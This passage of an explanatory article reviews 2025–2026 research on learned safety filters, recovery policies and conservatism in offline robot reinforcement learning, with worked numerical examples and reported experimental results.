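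Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm playing Jenga replay 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82 percent of the replays with LatentSafe and 8 percent with UNISafe. Because the test used only sequences that had caused a collapse, it doesn't measure how often a filter would block a harmless move.

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. It therefore doesn't replace state correction, which is meant for a robot that has already been pushed off course, for example by a gust of wind. If even the backup action has an uncertainty above ε, the filter halts the robot and asks for human help. Halting is usually safe for a delivery robot on a sidewalk, but not on a railway track.

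### Removing unsafe states from the log

Another approach cleans the data so that familiar states are also safe. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a behavior policy that is supposed to visit only safe states. They build it from a trusted controller, or fit it to a dataset after removing every transition that visits an unsafe state. The policy doesn't have to be good, but it has to be varied enough for the learner to find improvements.

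The method then trains Q-values with a KL penalty for departing from the behavior policy, and derives the final policy from them. With a fixed set of actions, that policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_b is the behavior policy and λ sets how closely the new policy follows it. Take the robot that has only ever braked or coasted at one spot. If it braked 70 percent of the time, the Q-values for braking and coasting are 3 and 4, and λ = 1, then the new policy brakes 46 percent of the time and coasts 54 percent. Acceleration has a probability of 0 under π_b, so it stays at 0 even if the network wrongly estimates its Q-value at 9.

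This protection depends on π_b being exactly 0 for unsafe actions. Lim and colleagues caution that fitting a policy to safe data doesn't strictly guarantee safety, because the fitted policy may give some probability to states outside the dataset, so they use the fitted policy only as a constraint during training. In the example, if the fitted policy gave acceleration a probability of 0.1 percent and the Q-value were still 9, the final policy would accelerate 21 percent of the time. The KL penalty during Q-learning should make such a large Q-value error less likely.

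The company also has to decide which states are unsafe. If only a fall counts as unsafe, cleaning removes the 100 transitions into a fall and leaves 450 of the 550 log lines with a wheel off the curb. Of those 450 lines, 89 percent come from robots that were about to fall. If a wheel off the curb counts as unsafe, cleaning removes all 550 lines, including the rescues. If a passer-by then pushes a robot off the curb, the cleaned log has no example of how to get back.

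Cleaning also removes the examples a safety test needs to learn which states are dangerous. In the car experiment, UNISafe was least accurate, at 0.84, when trained on the log without unsafe states. In the block experiment, the filter trained only on successful trials failed more often than UNISafe (28 versus 20 percent), but it had half as many training trajectories, so the missing failures may not explain the whole difference.

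### A separate policy for recoveries

Recoveries are most useful when the robot is in trouble, so some researchers collect them on purpose and train a second policy on them. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, do this for robots that first learn offline and then continue to learn by trial and error. They want to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as a broken glass or an object pushed out of reach. In simulation, their method, FARL, uses three kinds of data:

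- 20 trajectories of the task itself, from a moderately skilled policy;
- 120 trajectories in which a scripted controller escapes from near-failure states;
- 20,000 to 200,000 transitions that include failures, which they get by adding noise to the pretrained policy's actions.

A world model learns from the task data and the failure data to predict violations of the safety rules. Before each action, it simulates the next few steps under the task policy and adds up the chances of a violation, giving later steps less weight. Suppose the predicted chances are 1, 5 and 20 percent and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.162, or about 0.22. If the total exceeds a set limit, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Both the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy continues to learn.

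During a million steps of further learning on four simulated tasks, FARL had on average 43.6 percent fewer episodes with failures than Uni-O4, the method it extends, which has no recovery policy. In a soccer task where the ball had to stay in bounds, replacing FARL's recovery policy with planning based on the world model raised the number of episodes with failures from 879 to 2,023. FARL still had hundreds or thousands of episodes with failures in every task.

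On a real robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1 percent over 50 training episodes per task. Li and colleagues also report that it raised performance by 11.3 percent on average, but this figure matches FARL's improvement over its own starting scores. Uni-O4 improved by 15.0 percent on the same measure, although it started lower and finished behind FARL on two of the three tasks. The evidence that FARL reduces failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves learning.

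FARL's trigger uses predicted danger alone, so it is a safety test without a familiarity test. If the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome in an unfamiliar place, the recovery policy never takes over. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add the missing test. Their safety critic takes the robot's observations and a proposed action and outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The first gives the predicted risk of a violation, and the other three give the uncertainty,

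β / (ν(α − 1)),

where ν measures how much evidence supports the prediction. If β = 1 and α = 3, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν = 1 and 0.05 when ν = 10. In their experiment with a real arm that inserts a USB plug, recovery starts if the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45. An action with a predicted risk of only 0.2 would therefore trigger recovery when ν = 1 but not when ν = 10.

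To collect recovery data, a person steered the robot back from near-failure states, producing 150 trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. Shithil and Liu then trained the recovery policy offline to lower the predicted risk while staying close to the demonstrations. The reward doesn't include uncertainty, so it trains the policy to move away from danger rather than back toward familiar states.

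Adding an uncertainty trigger to the risk trigger cut the robot's unsafe events during training from 234 to 154 on a block task, from 360 to 310 on a task of placing a nut on a peg, and from 32 to 15 on the USB task. It also raised the USB success rate from 66 to 83 percent. An older critic that estimates only risk did about as well as the new critic without its uncertainty trigger, so the gain seems to come from the trigger and not from a better estimate of risk.

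Over the three tasks combined, using both an uncertainty trigger and a risk trigger led to 23.5 percent fewer unsafe events than using the risk trigger alone and 31.1 percent fewer than using the uncertainty trigger alone. These figures imply about 11 percent more unsafe events with the uncertainty trigger alone than with the risk trigger alone. In this experiment at least, neither trigger could replace the other.

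The critic still misses many unsafe trajectories in changed conditions, detecting only 48 percent of them on the nut task with altered visuals and layouts. Both papers count unsafe events while the task policy is still learning, so their results don't show how often a finished policy would fail in deployment.

A recovery policy that learned from near-failure states can itself be off-distribution if it takes over early, when the robot is still far from danger. FARL mostly calls its recovery policy when a predicted failure is close, which is where the policy's training data come from. SEVI can also call its recovery policy because of uncertainty, for example in the middle of the new footbridge. The policy has never seen a footbridge, and it was trained only to lower predicted risk, an estimate that the critic has just marked as unreliable. FARL's theoretical guarantee avoids this problem by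 assuming that the recovery policy usually picks a safe action in any state, which 120 demonstrations can't establish.

Testing the backup policy directly would reveal some of these errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, point out that a learned safe policy may not preserve safety and can do worse than its learned safety value. To measure the gap, they sample one state from each of many trajectories and run the safe policy from there. If the learned value is 0.3 and the run reaches −0.1, the overestimate is 0.4. They take a high percentile of these overestimates and subtract it from every learned value. With a correction of 0.25, the robot switches to the safe policy when the learned value falls to 0.25 instead of 0.

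This means switching earlier, which changes the states in which the safe policy takes over. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the first calibration may not hold for those states, so they run the complete system on new trajectories and calculate a second guarantee from the results. The second guarantee accounts for early takeovers, as long as the robot is deployed in conditions like those of the test.

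### What caution costs

A filter that treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe will refuse the footbridge every day, and an offline learner won't collect the data that could change this. Seo and colleagues faced a similar problem in their simulation, where a car avoiding the obstacle may drive off the edge of the map into an area that is safe but unfamiliar. They tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. They could do this because they already knew the area outside was safe, but a robot company would have to find that out for each new footbridge.

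A filter can also refuse familiar and safe actions if it can't tell them from dangerous ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this comes from the latent. They sort logged transitions into cells with similar latents and similar actions. Suppose one cell contains 95 safe crossings and 5 falls, because the latent doesn't record whether the pavement was icy. A filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse the falls without also refusing the safe crossings. The *overlap* is the share of all safe logged transitions that lie in such mixed cells. The paper proves that this is the smallest share that a filter of this kind can refuse while accepting no unsafe logged transitions.

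They tested three latents in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block placed at random. Only the camera images showed the block. The filters they ran used a trained classifier instead of cells, and they calibrated all three to accept about 2 percent of the hazardous actions:

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
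|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The planner's, with safety labels added in training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision. With a filter that used a separate latent, the ball reached as many goals and collisions fell to 7 percent. The planner's own latent left out the block almost completely, so a filter that used it refused many safe actions and still accepted 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block. This failure was hard to see in the filter's overall results, where it accepted 2 percent of hazards, because most hazards involved the walls.

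Refusals add up over an episode because the ball brakes whenever the filter refuses an action. The filter with the planner's latent refused 30 percent of safe actions in the test data, and it left the ball stuck in 61 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal. The share of safe actions refused depends on how many hazards the company will tolerate. When Mootz and colleagues allowed only 0.2 percent of hazards through, the filter with the separate latent refused 28 percent of safe actions, and the one with the planner's latent refused 67 percent. When they allowed 20 percent through, both refused about 4 percent.

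None of these refusals came from a rule against unfamiliar states, so adding such a rule could cause more. The experiment used one maze, one world model and random actions for calibration, and a planner's actions may be easier or harder to judge. But the results suggest that some unnecessary refusals come from missing information, and that a better latent can reduce them without accepting more hazards.

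### Sorting unfamiliar actions by where they lead

Refusing fewer unfamiliar actions also requires a way to tell the promising ones from the dangerous ones. DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, tries to do this by checking whether the predicted next state is familiar and how valuable it is. Before that, it uses a separate diffusion model, trained on the logged actions in each state, to decide whether the action itself is unfamiliar.

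The percentile used as the cut-off determines how cautious both tests are. At the 95th percentile, for example, 5 percent of the logged states would count as unfamiliar, and more would at a lower percentile.

For actions it classifies as beneficial, DOSER pulls the Q-value toward

η × (Q-value of the best familiar action + difference between the values of the two next states),

where η is a scaling factor. In the earlier example, coasting is the best familiar action, with a Q-value of 4, and the network estimates 9 for accelerating. If accelerating leads to a familiar state worth 0.5 more than the one that coasting leads to, and η = 1, the target is 4.5. The bonus therefore also lowers an inflated estimate, because it ties the unfamiliar action's Q-value to one the log supports.

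DOSER would let the robot take an unlogged shortcut across the grass back to a familiar sidewalk. It would still penalize driving onto the footbridge or the embankment, because both lead to unfamiliar states. The method relaxes the penalty on unfamiliar actions but keeps the one on unfamiliar states. It also relies on value, whereas a safety test would use the chance of failure.

*Beyond Penalization* reports higher benchmark rewards than earlier methods, especially on logs of mediocre behavior, but these scores don't measure how often the agent fails. DOSER also tests whether a *predicted* next state is familiar, and the dynamics model that predicts it was trained only on logged transitions. In Seo and colleagues' example, the car entered a danger zone missing from the logs, and the world model immediately placed it back in a safe, familiar spot. A similar error in DOSER could make an action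 that leads onto the embankment seem to lead back to the sidewalk, and the action would then get a bonus. Testing the transition itself as well, as UNISafe does, might catch some of these errors.
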